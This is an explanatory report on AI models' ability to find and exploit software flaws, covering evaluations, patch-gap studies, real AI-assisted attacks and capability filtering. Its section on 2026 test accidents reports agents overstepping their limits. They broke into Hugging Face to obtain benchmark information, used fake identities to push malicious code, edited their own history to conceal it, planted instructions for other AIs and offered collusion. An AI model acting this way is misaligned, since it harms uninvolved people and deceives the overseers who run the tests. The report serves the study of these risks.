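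- Strengthen everything else with passkeys or multi-factor login, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents, and remove unsupported software.

The NCSC acknowledges that none of this is new, but it expects models anyone can download will probably reach similar ability during 2027, which limits the time organisations have to act. KBY Technologies adds that a median cost of $168 is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker.

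AISI's test supports the advice to reduce the number of places where an intruder could get in, which matters more if an intruder with one foothold can cheaply take over a whole network. But the test gives no direct evidence that faster updates would have stopped the models, because AISI didn't compare updated machines with outdated ones. Models that can do original research may also find flaws for which no update exists.

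### Accidents during tests in 2026

AISI allowed no internet access during the Zero Energy runs. Four months earlier, it had routinely allowed access in its cyber tests, and agents (models that act through tools) had used it against people unconnected to the test. This was one of several such cases in 2026.

On 27 July, OpenAI disclosed an accident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had been attempting the ExploitGym benchmark in an isolated environment with some safeguards reduced. They gained access to the internet and identified Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark, according to Paubox's *AI Safety Institute discloses cases of models acting without authorization* (2026). Such an intrusion harms an outside company and can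 also invalidate the test, because a model that finds the answers may score well without writing the exploits itself.

AISI had its own accident between 25 and 28 July, while comparing a new range with an existing one. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond their task and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

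The maintainer refused to approve the code. Agents also sent harmful files or misleading messages to other people, planted malicious instructions for other AI systems to find, and left messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge. AISI found no resulting harm, which it credited to good security practice and human caution. But it said that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were vigilant rather than because a reliable technical barrier stopped them.

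Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models stayed within their task in all 44 of their runs. The actions were closely connected, and some later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so one bad run could lead to others. For this reason, the 9 runs out of 43 don't show that Mythos 5 acts this way 21% of the time.

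AISI had deliberately given the agents in its test internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents hadn't escaped, but press reports grouped the case with escapes. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026), for example, covers it alongside two further OpenAI accidents disclosed the same day. In one of those, an agent broke into a real website.

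Several other decisions and mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable by permitted means, but agents also overstepped in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, according to the legal news service Out-Law, which cites AISI's technical report. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security system raised the alarm on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

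In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Most of these cases began when a model worked around a restriction. Anthropic considered the effects minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, but the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Haiku 4.5 is one of the weakest models at writing exploits, so testers can't assume that a model with little hacking ability is safe to leave online.

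### What testers changed

After the July accident, AISI warned GitHub, the site that hosts the open-source project, and worked with it to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted. It also paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that most testing could resume. The institute had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. It had also promised to check that every task could be solved by the intended route.

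Despite those checks, the next range, Zero Energy, gave the models a foothold that AISI had not intended. This November mistake made the test easier, whereas the one in July had pushed agents towards forbidden methods. Because internet access was off, it put nobody outside the institute at risk.

Anthropic suspended live internet access for all of its internal evaluations. In August, soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI announced tighter security and a pause in work related to Astra. OpenAI says Astra was not involved in the intrusion.

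Governments have begun to give other testers similar advice. In November the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, published *Securing AI testing environments* (2026). It tells organisations to limit an agent's permissions, use login details that expire quickly, and practise shutting a test down. It also warns them not to rely only on instructions to the model or its built-in safeguards. AISI should therefore have included explicit prohibitions, but they would not have been enough on their own.

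### Realism and safety

AISI's reason for allowing internet access was sound but incomplete. Real attackers can search for information and download tools, so an offline test may underestimate what a model could do for them. But an online test puts people at risk who have not agreed to take part, and the risk grows as models get better at the skills being tested. AISI acknowledges that it accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

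The offline runs on Zero Energy show that testers can learn a great deal from a somewhat less realistic test. A model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 without the internet could hardly have scored higher with it, though it might have worked faster. Failures are harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol's result may be partly due to the lack of outside information and tools, and testers can't tell how much from an offline test.

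*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) cites experts who think testers can largely control such agents with established security practices. The July accident gives this view some support. A routine code review stopped the worst attempt, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it safely in an isolated environment. AISI had used network controls in its other evaluations but not in this one, and a failure to apply known precautions is easier to correct than a lack of any.

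Safer tests may still give misleading evidence about how models behave. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes measuring a model's tendency to cause harm from measuring specific capabilities. AISI's July test was meant to measure capability but accidentally produced evidence about tendency. The institute could not establish when the agents were treating the people they contacted as real and when they were treating them as part of an exercise. If the agents treated everything as an exercise, the result may exaggerate their tendency to cause harm in ordinary use, although the risk to the people receiving the messages was the same either way.

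The same uncertainty applies to the good results. Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested caused the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If awareness was the cause, a model that behaves well in an artificial, sealed-off range might behave worse in a real network.

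Stopping tests also has drawbacks. While AISI's riskiest evaluations were on hold for about two months, the British government had less independent evidence about new models, and developers were still using their own models internally. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now appear earlier, during development, so it is not safe to wait until a model is ready for release before testing it.

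Testers can make a closed range more realistic without endangering outsiders by adding machines, simulated staff or active defenders, none of which requires an internet connection. In May, AISI said it was working on adding active defences to its ranges, which would help answer the main question that Zero Energy left open.

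## Tests on current software and evidence from real attacks

A model can't have memorised a zero-day, because its training data can't describe a flaw that nobody knew about. This was one reason Carlini and colleagues tested Claude Mythos Preview by having it search current software for zero-days.

The results are hard to compare between models, however, because developers can fix the flaws one model finds before the next model is tested. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. If a later model finds fewer, it may be worse at finding flaws, or Firefox may have fewer left.

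### Anthropic's sweep of open-source projects

Anthropic's in-house OSS-Fuzz test covers about a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, a service that automatically tests important open-source software. In the comparison Anthropic published in April 2026, each model had one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where these programs take in data. Anthropic graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier severity scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what the program does next (tier 5).

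| Severity of crash | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | 150–175 at tier 1, about 100 at tier 2 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | A handful |
| Tier 5 | 0 | 10 |

In the lowest tiers, Mythos Preview produced between two and four times as many crashes as Opus 4.6, depending on whether the tier 1 figure for Opus includes its tier 2 crashes. In the highest tier, Mythos Preview succeeded on ten separate targets and Opus 4.6 on none. Those ten targets had every available fix installed, so Mythos Preview could not have relied on a known flaw that already had a fix.

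The model succeeded in ten of 7,000 runs, or about one in 700, far below its 72.4% on Anthropic's Firefox test. The two figures are compatible because the model starts the Firefox test with a set of known crashes, whereas here it had a single try at finding a flaw in a program that might not contain a serious one. For someone who can afford thousands of runs, the number of successes matters more than the rate.

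Anthropic also ran longer searches of individual programs. It gave the model each program's source code and a working copy isolated from the internet, and asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked on different files, and another copy then screened out their trivial reports.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that was 27 years old. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", since nobody could have known which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on the video software FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000. One of the flaws they found was 16 years old, even though FFmpeg is among the programs most heavily tested by automatic tools.

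A flaw's age measures how long people missed it, and is a poor guide to how much harm an attacker could do with it. Anthropic thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not control it. Mythos Preview could not write a working exploit for a third flaw that Anthropic described at length, in software that runs virtual machines. It did write working exploits for other flaws, including one in the FreeBSD operating system that gave an attacker with no login full control of a server.

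Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. The anecdote shows that a novice can succeed this way, but estimating how often would require counting any failed attempts as well.

### Checking what the model found

Anthropic concentrated on memory errors partly because they are easy to confirm. A standard tool detects them when the program runs, so a model's false reports are easy to rule out. Anthropic reported 112 Firefox flaws found by Opus 4.6 to Mozilla, and all of them were real.

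Severity is harder to check because it involves judgment. Anthropic had security contractors review 198 of Mythos Preview's reports before sending them to maintainers. The contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this agreement held for the remaining findings, the model had found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity.

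That extrapolation is weaker than the 89% suggests, because Anthropic sends its contractors the flaws that look most severe, so the 198 reports were not a random sample of everything the model had found. Later evidence also pointed against it. In an update to its ledger of disclosed vulnerabilities, Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had rated flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity objects that the ledger gives ratings from the model, a security firm and the maintainer without the metrics behind them. Readers therefore can't tell why the ratings differ or whether everyone used the same standard.

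Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, and had been tracking Anthropic's disclosures since April. Nearly three weeks after the ledger launched, it still listed only 27 fixed findings, although Anthropic's announcement referred to 88 published advisories. Ten undisclosed findings had passed the 90-day limit in Anthropic's policy, and another 168 were due to reach it within a month. In several cases, the patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report of the flaw. Someone else had probably found those flaws first, so a flaw that a zero-day search counts as unknown may have been unknown only to the tester.

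According to the ledger, Anthropic had 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities and had reported 1,596 of them to maintainers in about 60 days. It had validated only 467 of those it reported, and passed on the other 1,129 unchecked because maintainers asked for them. At that pace, reporting the rest would take more than two years. Many candidates will turn out to be false or trivial, but people have to check them to find out. Garrity worries that attackers may discover some of the real ones in the meantime.

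Even a confirmed flaw may be of little use to an attacker on its own. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that some of the flaws let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox, but only after taking over the sandboxed part with another flaw. Fixing them still helps, because a future attacker might need them.

The number of entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities is also an unreliable measure of security, because software makers don't have to list the flaws they find themselves (Braun and Kerschbaumer, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, 2026). Mozilla used to group the memory errors it found internally under one entry, and now publishes an advisory for each. Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities in October, as counted in Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), and the list would have been shorter under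 the old practice.

### Exploits from published patches

Attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes instead of finding a new flaw. This used to be slow. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the relevant patch, and a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks in 2023. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, measured how much faster Anthropic's models could turn a patch into an exploit.

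The tests used 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. For Firefox, the model received the source code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and versions of the engine from before and after the fix. For Windows, it had no original source code, only the compiled programs, automatic reconstructions of their source code, and Microsoft's short public notice. It had no internet access in either test.

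Each model had three attempts at each vulnerability, first to produce a crash and then a working exploit. An exploit for the browser engine had to read a secret file, as in Anthropic's earlier Firefox test, but here it also had to fail on the patched version. A Windows exploit had to give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| Task | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
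| Firefox, crash | 14 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Firefox, working exploit | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Windows, crash | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Windows, working exploit | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Mythos Preview could use 18 of the 21 Windows vulnerabilities to crash the system at least once in three attempts, and it produced 8 exploits. Headlines such as Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* make the two figures easy to confuse, though the article reports both correctly.

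Opus 4.8 was close behind Mythos Preview at causing crashes but far behind at turning them into exploits. Several times it produced most of the parts of a full Windows exploit but failed to join them. Mythos Preview was also more consistent. When Xiao and colleagues gave three models 50 attempts to cause a crash with each Firefox flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded every time on seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 did so on only one each.

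Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour, 18 days before Mozilla released the version that fixed the flaw. It finished all eight Firefox exploits in roughly 12 hours. On Windows, producing the 18 crashes cost about $2,200 and the eight exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 per exploit. The slowest exploit took about 5.7 hours. Microsoft's automatic update service, by comparison, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled machines and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

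The results support a narrower claim than Anthropic's conclusion that a lone operator could now turn "a month's worth of patches into working exploits in a single afternoon". 13 of the 21 Windows patches and 10 of the 18 Firefox patches yielded no exploit. The exploits that worked were also not complete attacks. The Firefox ones were effective only against the engine, separate from the rest of the browser, and the Windows ones required the attacker to already have an account on the machine.

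The study also compared the model's results with Microsoft's forecasts. Microsoft had judged exploitation less likely or unlikely for 14 of the 21 vulnerabilities, and Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 13 of those. Anthropic suggests that Microsoft may need to recalibrate its ratings. The crashes are weak evidence for this, because Microsoft was forecasting exploitation, not crashes. Mythos Preview's full exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had rated "Exploitation Unlikely" is much stronger evidence.

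In June, few attackers could have repeated these results. The only model that produced a Windows exploit was not available to the public, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards on the public models it tested.

### An open-weight model against six Firefox releases

Such restrictions and safeguards don't bind people who use an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks first among open-weight models for cyber ability. Epoch AI then tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the patch gap in Firefox.

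Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. In one experiment, GLM-5.3 received a current version of Firefox, simple tools and the information public on the day of that version's release. The goal was a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker as soon as the visitor opened the page. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the full study, says the testers first told the model to look for unshipped fixes and gave it no further help.

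The model succeeded against all six browser versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report a computing cost of about $1,000 per version. They allowed 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. These exploits went further than those in Anthropic's June study because they worked against the whole browser and stole a file.

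The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment, or at least $17,000 per version. An attacker might not need to spend that much, and would pay for the preparation only once. So $1,000 is a fair estimate for someone who already has a working set-up, but too low for someone starting from nothing.

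Several of the six successes depended on the same zero-day, so they are not independent evidence that published fixes are enough for an attack. Against the newest versions, GLM-5.3 also needed a second, unpublished vulnerability, which it found by itself in every attempt, according to KIberblick. Epoch AI reported the flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make such attacks harder. Until someone repeats the test on later versions, it is unclear how often an unshipped fix alone would let GLM-5.3 reach a user's files.

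The same approach failed against Chrome after about another $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because a more capable open-weight model or better instructions might succeed. No provider's safeguards interrupted the work on Firefox. The testers had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would.

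Both studies recommend shipping fixes faster, and Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates. Weekly updates would still have been too slow in Epoch AI's test, where the model needed less than two days. Epoch AI therefore also advises developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, which is difficult for projects that work in public. It is more concerned about routers and phones, where updates often take weeks or months.

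### AI in observed attacks

In the best-known early case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few key decisions. Claude wrote some exploit code, but the attackers depended mostly on common, publicly available hacking tools. The model also overstated its successes and sometimes invented login details that didn't work. The case is good evidence that models could already automate much of an intrusion, though it reveals little about their skill with new flaws.

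Six months later, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI (*Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). A criminal group had planned to use the exploit to get past two-factor login in a mass attack on a popular tool for managing computer systems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the attackers' mistakes probably prevented it from working properly, and that the tool's maker has since issued a patch.

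SiliconANGLE describes this as the first confirmed case, but Google inferred the use of AI from signs in the code, including textbook formatting and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the program. They are weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the code. Google has "high confidence" that AI helped to find the flaw and write the program.

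By November 2026, some attackers had automated the process that the patch-gap studies tested. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system that Google found on an exposed server. The system studied new patches for popular web applications, wrote exploits and launched them. A comment in one file called the project a "pilot". Google says this was the first time it had seen attackers automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation with no human involved. The server also held stolen data and more conventional tools for breaking into websites, so it is unclear how much of the theft was due to the AI-written exploits.

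Other attackers have adopted AI tools built for authorised security testing. On 13 November, the FBI warned that people had been using one of these, ARTEX, against banks, hospitals, government bodies and other organisations since at least August. Google finds that such tools can exploit simple vulnerabilities and adapt to what they encounter, but their noisy activity makes them easier to catch.

AI used for defence can put users at risk, as two critical flaws in PHP showed in October 2026. PHP is a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, after researchers found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. News of the flaws had leaked early, and many people expected attackers with AI to exploit them before site owners could update.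 The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

Attackers did exploit the flaws, and a Security NEXT headline reports a warning from the US authorities. But five days after the fixes, SC Media UK reported successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, and no mass exploitation. Markovic says defenders had trouble judging the danger partly because of a flood of AI-written exploits "that are claimed to work but don't". A rapid response by site owners may have prevented a mass attack in those first days, so its absence doesn't show that the fear was groundless.

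### Old flaws and new ones

Sanabria (September 2026) argued in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that most criminals don't need new exploits, because they want money with as little effort as possible and flaws that are years old still get them into plenty of companies. Sanabria accepted that attackers use AI for phishing messages, copying websites and parts of the intrusion, but had seen no increase in the use of zero-days.

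Two weeks later, the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), whose figures partly support this view. Mascellino (2026) gives the monthly averages in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*.

| Vulnerabilities that attackers exploited | 2025, monthly average | January–August 2026, monthly average |
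|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (the difference) | 2.5 | 7 |

N-days nearly tripled and account for most of the growth. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to study patches and published proofs of concept, because this is easier than finding new flaws. But the number of vulnerabilities disclosed each month also rose, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, so attackers would probably have exploited more N-days even without AI.

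Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month, an increase of more than a third, though Mascellino calls the rise marginal. Much of the increase came from August, when attackers exploited 22; without that month, the average was between nine and ten. Paganini (2026), in *Google GTIG*, gives Google's earlier annual totals as 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. At 11 a month, attackers exploited about 88 in the first eight months of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025.

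Sanabria's statement was therefore reasonable for the months up to July but looks doubtful after August. One month isn't enough to establish a trend, especially since a single campaign may use several zero-days together. Still, the year was on course to exceed each of the previous three.

Google's totals can't be used to test the other half of Sanabria's argument. Greig (2026), in *Google*, explains that they cover only vulnerabilities that were both disclosed and exploited during the period, so a criminal who breaks into a hundred companies through a flaw from 2021 adds nothing to them. A vulnerability also counts once whether attackers use it against one target or ten thousand. The totals measure how many newly disclosed vulnerabilities attackers exploited, and the amount of damage could follow a quite different trend.

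The zero-day count is also incomplete, because Google Threat Intelligence Group includes only attacks that it or other reliable sources have detected. It revises its numbers as older incidents are discovered. It counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public, even if the maintainers already knew about it.

AI's effect on zero-day attacks also depends on who carries them out. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Google attributed 42 of the zero-days from 2025 to particular groups, and that companies selling surveillance tools were involved in 15 of those, more than state espionage groups were. These companies already employed people who could write exploits, so AI may save them time and money without adding many attacks to the total. AI would have a larger effect only if groups that never had such staff started using zero-days, as the criminals in Google's May report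 tried to do.

### Why ability and harm diverge

Attackers could still do serious damage with a model that scores poorly on exploit-writing tests, because some attacks don't need new exploits. At the time of the 2025 espionage campaign, Anthropic's models could almost never turn a browser flaw into an exploit, but the campaign succeeded in some cases because common tools and ordinary weaknesses were enough.

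Models can also be very good at writing exploits for months without visible harm. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April, and comparable public models had developers' filters. GLM-5.3 became available only at the end of August, as the period covered by Google's figures was ending. Those figures therefore mostly cover a time when few attackers had the strongest exploit-writing models, and they don't predict what will happen as more attackers get them.

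Whether attackers use an exploit also depends on its cost. A $1,000 exploit is cheap for a spy who wants one particular person's files, but expensive for a criminal who has no particular target and can break into a company for free through an old flaw. Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can carry out a whole attack. If companies follow the advice to patch faster, old flaws will become less useful, and some attackers may have to turn to newer ones.

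A working exploit seldom reveals who or what wrote it. Google recognised the exploit in its May report by careless features typical of model-written code, and found the automated system in November because its operator had left a server exposed. A more careful attacker would leave neither clue, so the known cases probably understate how often attackers use AI and how careful those attackers are. Google also sells security services, which gives it some commercial interest in reporting new threats, but the stolen data on the server is strong evidence of real attacks.

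Evidence from real attacks can also understate how much models have improved, because defenders use the same models to fix flaws. Attackers can no longer use the flaws that Mozilla fixed with the help of Mythos Preview against people with an up-to-date browser. According to The Next Web, Mozilla argues that cheap discovery will eventually favour defenders, because attackers have always profited from flaws that only months of expensive human work could find. If Mozilla is right, exploitation could stay level while models on both sides improve. But a fix protects only those who install it, and attackers can study it once it is published.

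In early 2026, an AI agent built by Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in remote-access software made by BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups by the end of the week. Nobody has shown that these attackers used AI. In Anthropic's tests, the first Firefox exploit took about an hour, but writing the exploit is only one part of a real attack.

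A laboratory test shows whether a model can do something under stated conditions, and how much it costs. It doesn't show how many people will want to do it, or whether a company's security staff would stop them. Records of attacks are better evidence of harm, but they arrive late and rarely show the cause. The time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw it fixes is more useful than the total from either kind of research, because both can measure it. If AI is responsible for the growth in N-day attacks, that time should have shortened after August 2026, when GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download.

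## Whether to train models to write exploits

Developers can deliberately train a model to write exploits, let the ability arise from general training, or try to suppress it. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to write exploits. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview gained the ability from general training. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic experimented with reducing the ability. Before any of these models, Anthropic had tried to improve only a model's defensive skills.

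### Improving defence alone

In October 2025, Anthropic said that a small research team had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to find vulnerabilities in code, patch them, and look for weaknesses in simulated systems. Anthropic said the team left out anything that would "clearly favor offensive work", such as malware writing and advanced exploits.

Until then, Claude's hacking skills had been a by-product of building a generally useful assistant, and Anthropic didn't want defenders to depend on skills it hadn't deliberately developed. Criminals were already benefiting from those skills, and one had used Claude to run a large data-extortion scheme that would previously have required a team.

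Sonnet 4.5 was better at defensive work than Sonnet 4. With one attempt per project, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5% of CyberGym's projects, compared with about 2% for Sonnet 4. With thirty attempts, it found them in over 33%. Its patching was less advanced. When Anthropic had Claude compare the model's patches with those written by people, Claude judged only 15% equivalent, although some of the others may have worked too, since there is often more than one way to fix a flaw.

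Sonnet 4.5 also got better at attacking, although Anthropic had aimed its extra training at defence. The model solved more Cybench puzzles with one attempt at each than Claude Opus 4.1, released two months earlier, had solved with ten. Anthropic presented this as evidence of progress on defence, even though solving a Cybench puzzle usually means exploiting something. Anthropic published no results for a version of the model without the extra training, so general improvements may explain much of the gain.

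### Exploit skill from general training

Six months later, Carlini and colleagues attributed Mythos Preview's exploit writing to better coding, reasoning and autonomy rather than to explicit training.

The two statements are consistent. In October, Anthropic was describing where it had directed its extra effort, and it didn't promise that exploit skill would stay low. But together the statements make it hard to believe that a developer can keep raising defensive skill without also raising offensive skill, because much of the work is the same. To confirm a suspected flaw, a model has to work out how to reach it and what the program does next, and an attacker has to know both before writing an exploit.

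Opus 4.6 was better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, which briefly seemed to show that the two skills could be separated. Mythos Preview closed that gap within a month, so the gap may only have meant that exploitation develops later than discovery.

Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, provides better evidence. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it "intentionally avoided" training this model and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. This policy is stricter than the one for Sonnet 4.5, which received extra training for defence. The Opus 5 system card compares Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 with Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest model for cyber tasks.

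| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where it reached the top grade | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench, runs with arbitrary code execution (of 410) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, simulated multi-stage attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 did much better on these tasks without any training aimed at them. Its rate of full exploits on the Firefox test was also higher, at 52.4% compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8.

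Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was worse at exploiting them, by a margin that depended on the test. It reached the top grade on less than a third as many targets as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, where a model has to find its own flaw, but succeeded in three-quarters as many runs on ExploitBench, where the model receives the patch. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 of attacking small, weakly protected networks from the inside.

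The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5: The System Card*, attributes the model's weaker performance on offence partly to the decision to avoid relevant training. This is plausible, but Anthropic has published no results for a version of Opus 5 with cyber training to compare it with, and its system card describes the training data only in general terms.

Models developed without cyber training can also perform very differently. Anthropic says it didn't optimise Claude Sonnet 5 for cyber tasks either, and that model never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench, while Opus 5 did so 99 times. Not training for exploitation may delay the ability, but it doesn't limit how far the ability can develop.

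### Trying to suppress it

Anthropic went further with Opus 4.7, which it released soon after announcing Mythos Preview. ITPro quotes the company as saying it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to lower them more than the model's other abilities.

The results are consistent with Anthropic's experiments having had some success. Mowshowitz concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 overall but similar in cyber ability. It also scored below Opus 4.6 in ExploitGym, where it tended to give up early. Nobody has shown that the experiments caused these results. If they did, they may have made the model less persistent without removing much of its skill.

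A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. The best evidence that this works comes from other fields. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data for models of many sizes. Filtering worked better on larger models. For the largest, they calculated that a filtered model would need about 7,000 times as much computing as an unfiltered one to reach the same performance on medical text. Removing individual words and word fragments worked better than removing whole documents, because it did less damage to abilities they wanted to keep.

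*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a similar experiment with biological knowledge that could be used to make weapons. Filtering left the models' general abilities unaffected, and the models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it.

Both experiments compared filtered models with unfiltered ones. Exploit writing may be harder to filter out than medicine or biology, because it depends less on a separate body of facts. If Mythos Preview's ability came from coding and reasoning, removing every published exploit from its training data would have left most of what produced that ability. Removing ordinary programming too would ruin the model for its main use.

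### What Beam shows about filtering

Reflection, an American developer of open-weight models, tried filtering the training data for its first model, Beam, which was built for coding. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the company says it excluded "operational offensive-cyber content", such as collections of exploits, malware source code and practical guidance on attacks. It also trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests.

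Reflection then tested Beam and other open-weight models on 50 private capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular. A model could run up to 1,000 commands to retrieve each flag.

| Difficulty | Challenges | Beam | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14 | 9 solved | Most solved all or nearly all |
| Medium | 21 | About half solved | About half to two-thirds solved |
| Hard | 14 | Second-highest number solved | Between 1 and 6 solved |
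| Expert | 1 | Not solved | One model solved it |

The two best models each solved 31 of the 50. Beam solved fewer, but more than any other Western open-weight model in the comparison. The filter therefore didn't stop Beam from becoming fairly capable at hacking by the standards of open models.

The results can't show whether Beam would have been more capable without the filter. Reflection would need to train a second model the same way on unfiltered data to test this, and it reports no such comparison. The refusal training also makes the scores harder to interpret, since a refusal would look like a failure. Beam scored relatively poorly on easy challenges but well on hard ones, which is strange. Refusals or gaps in its knowledge might explain this, but Reflection breaks the scores down by type and difficulty, not by the reason for failure.

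It is also unclear how thoroughly Reflection filtered the data. The report lists safety filters for duplicates, personal data and sexual content during Beam's main training phase, but none for hacking. Reflection adds that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms. The company may have removed the exploits and malware at another stage, such as when it chose its sources of code, but the report gives no figures for how much it removed.

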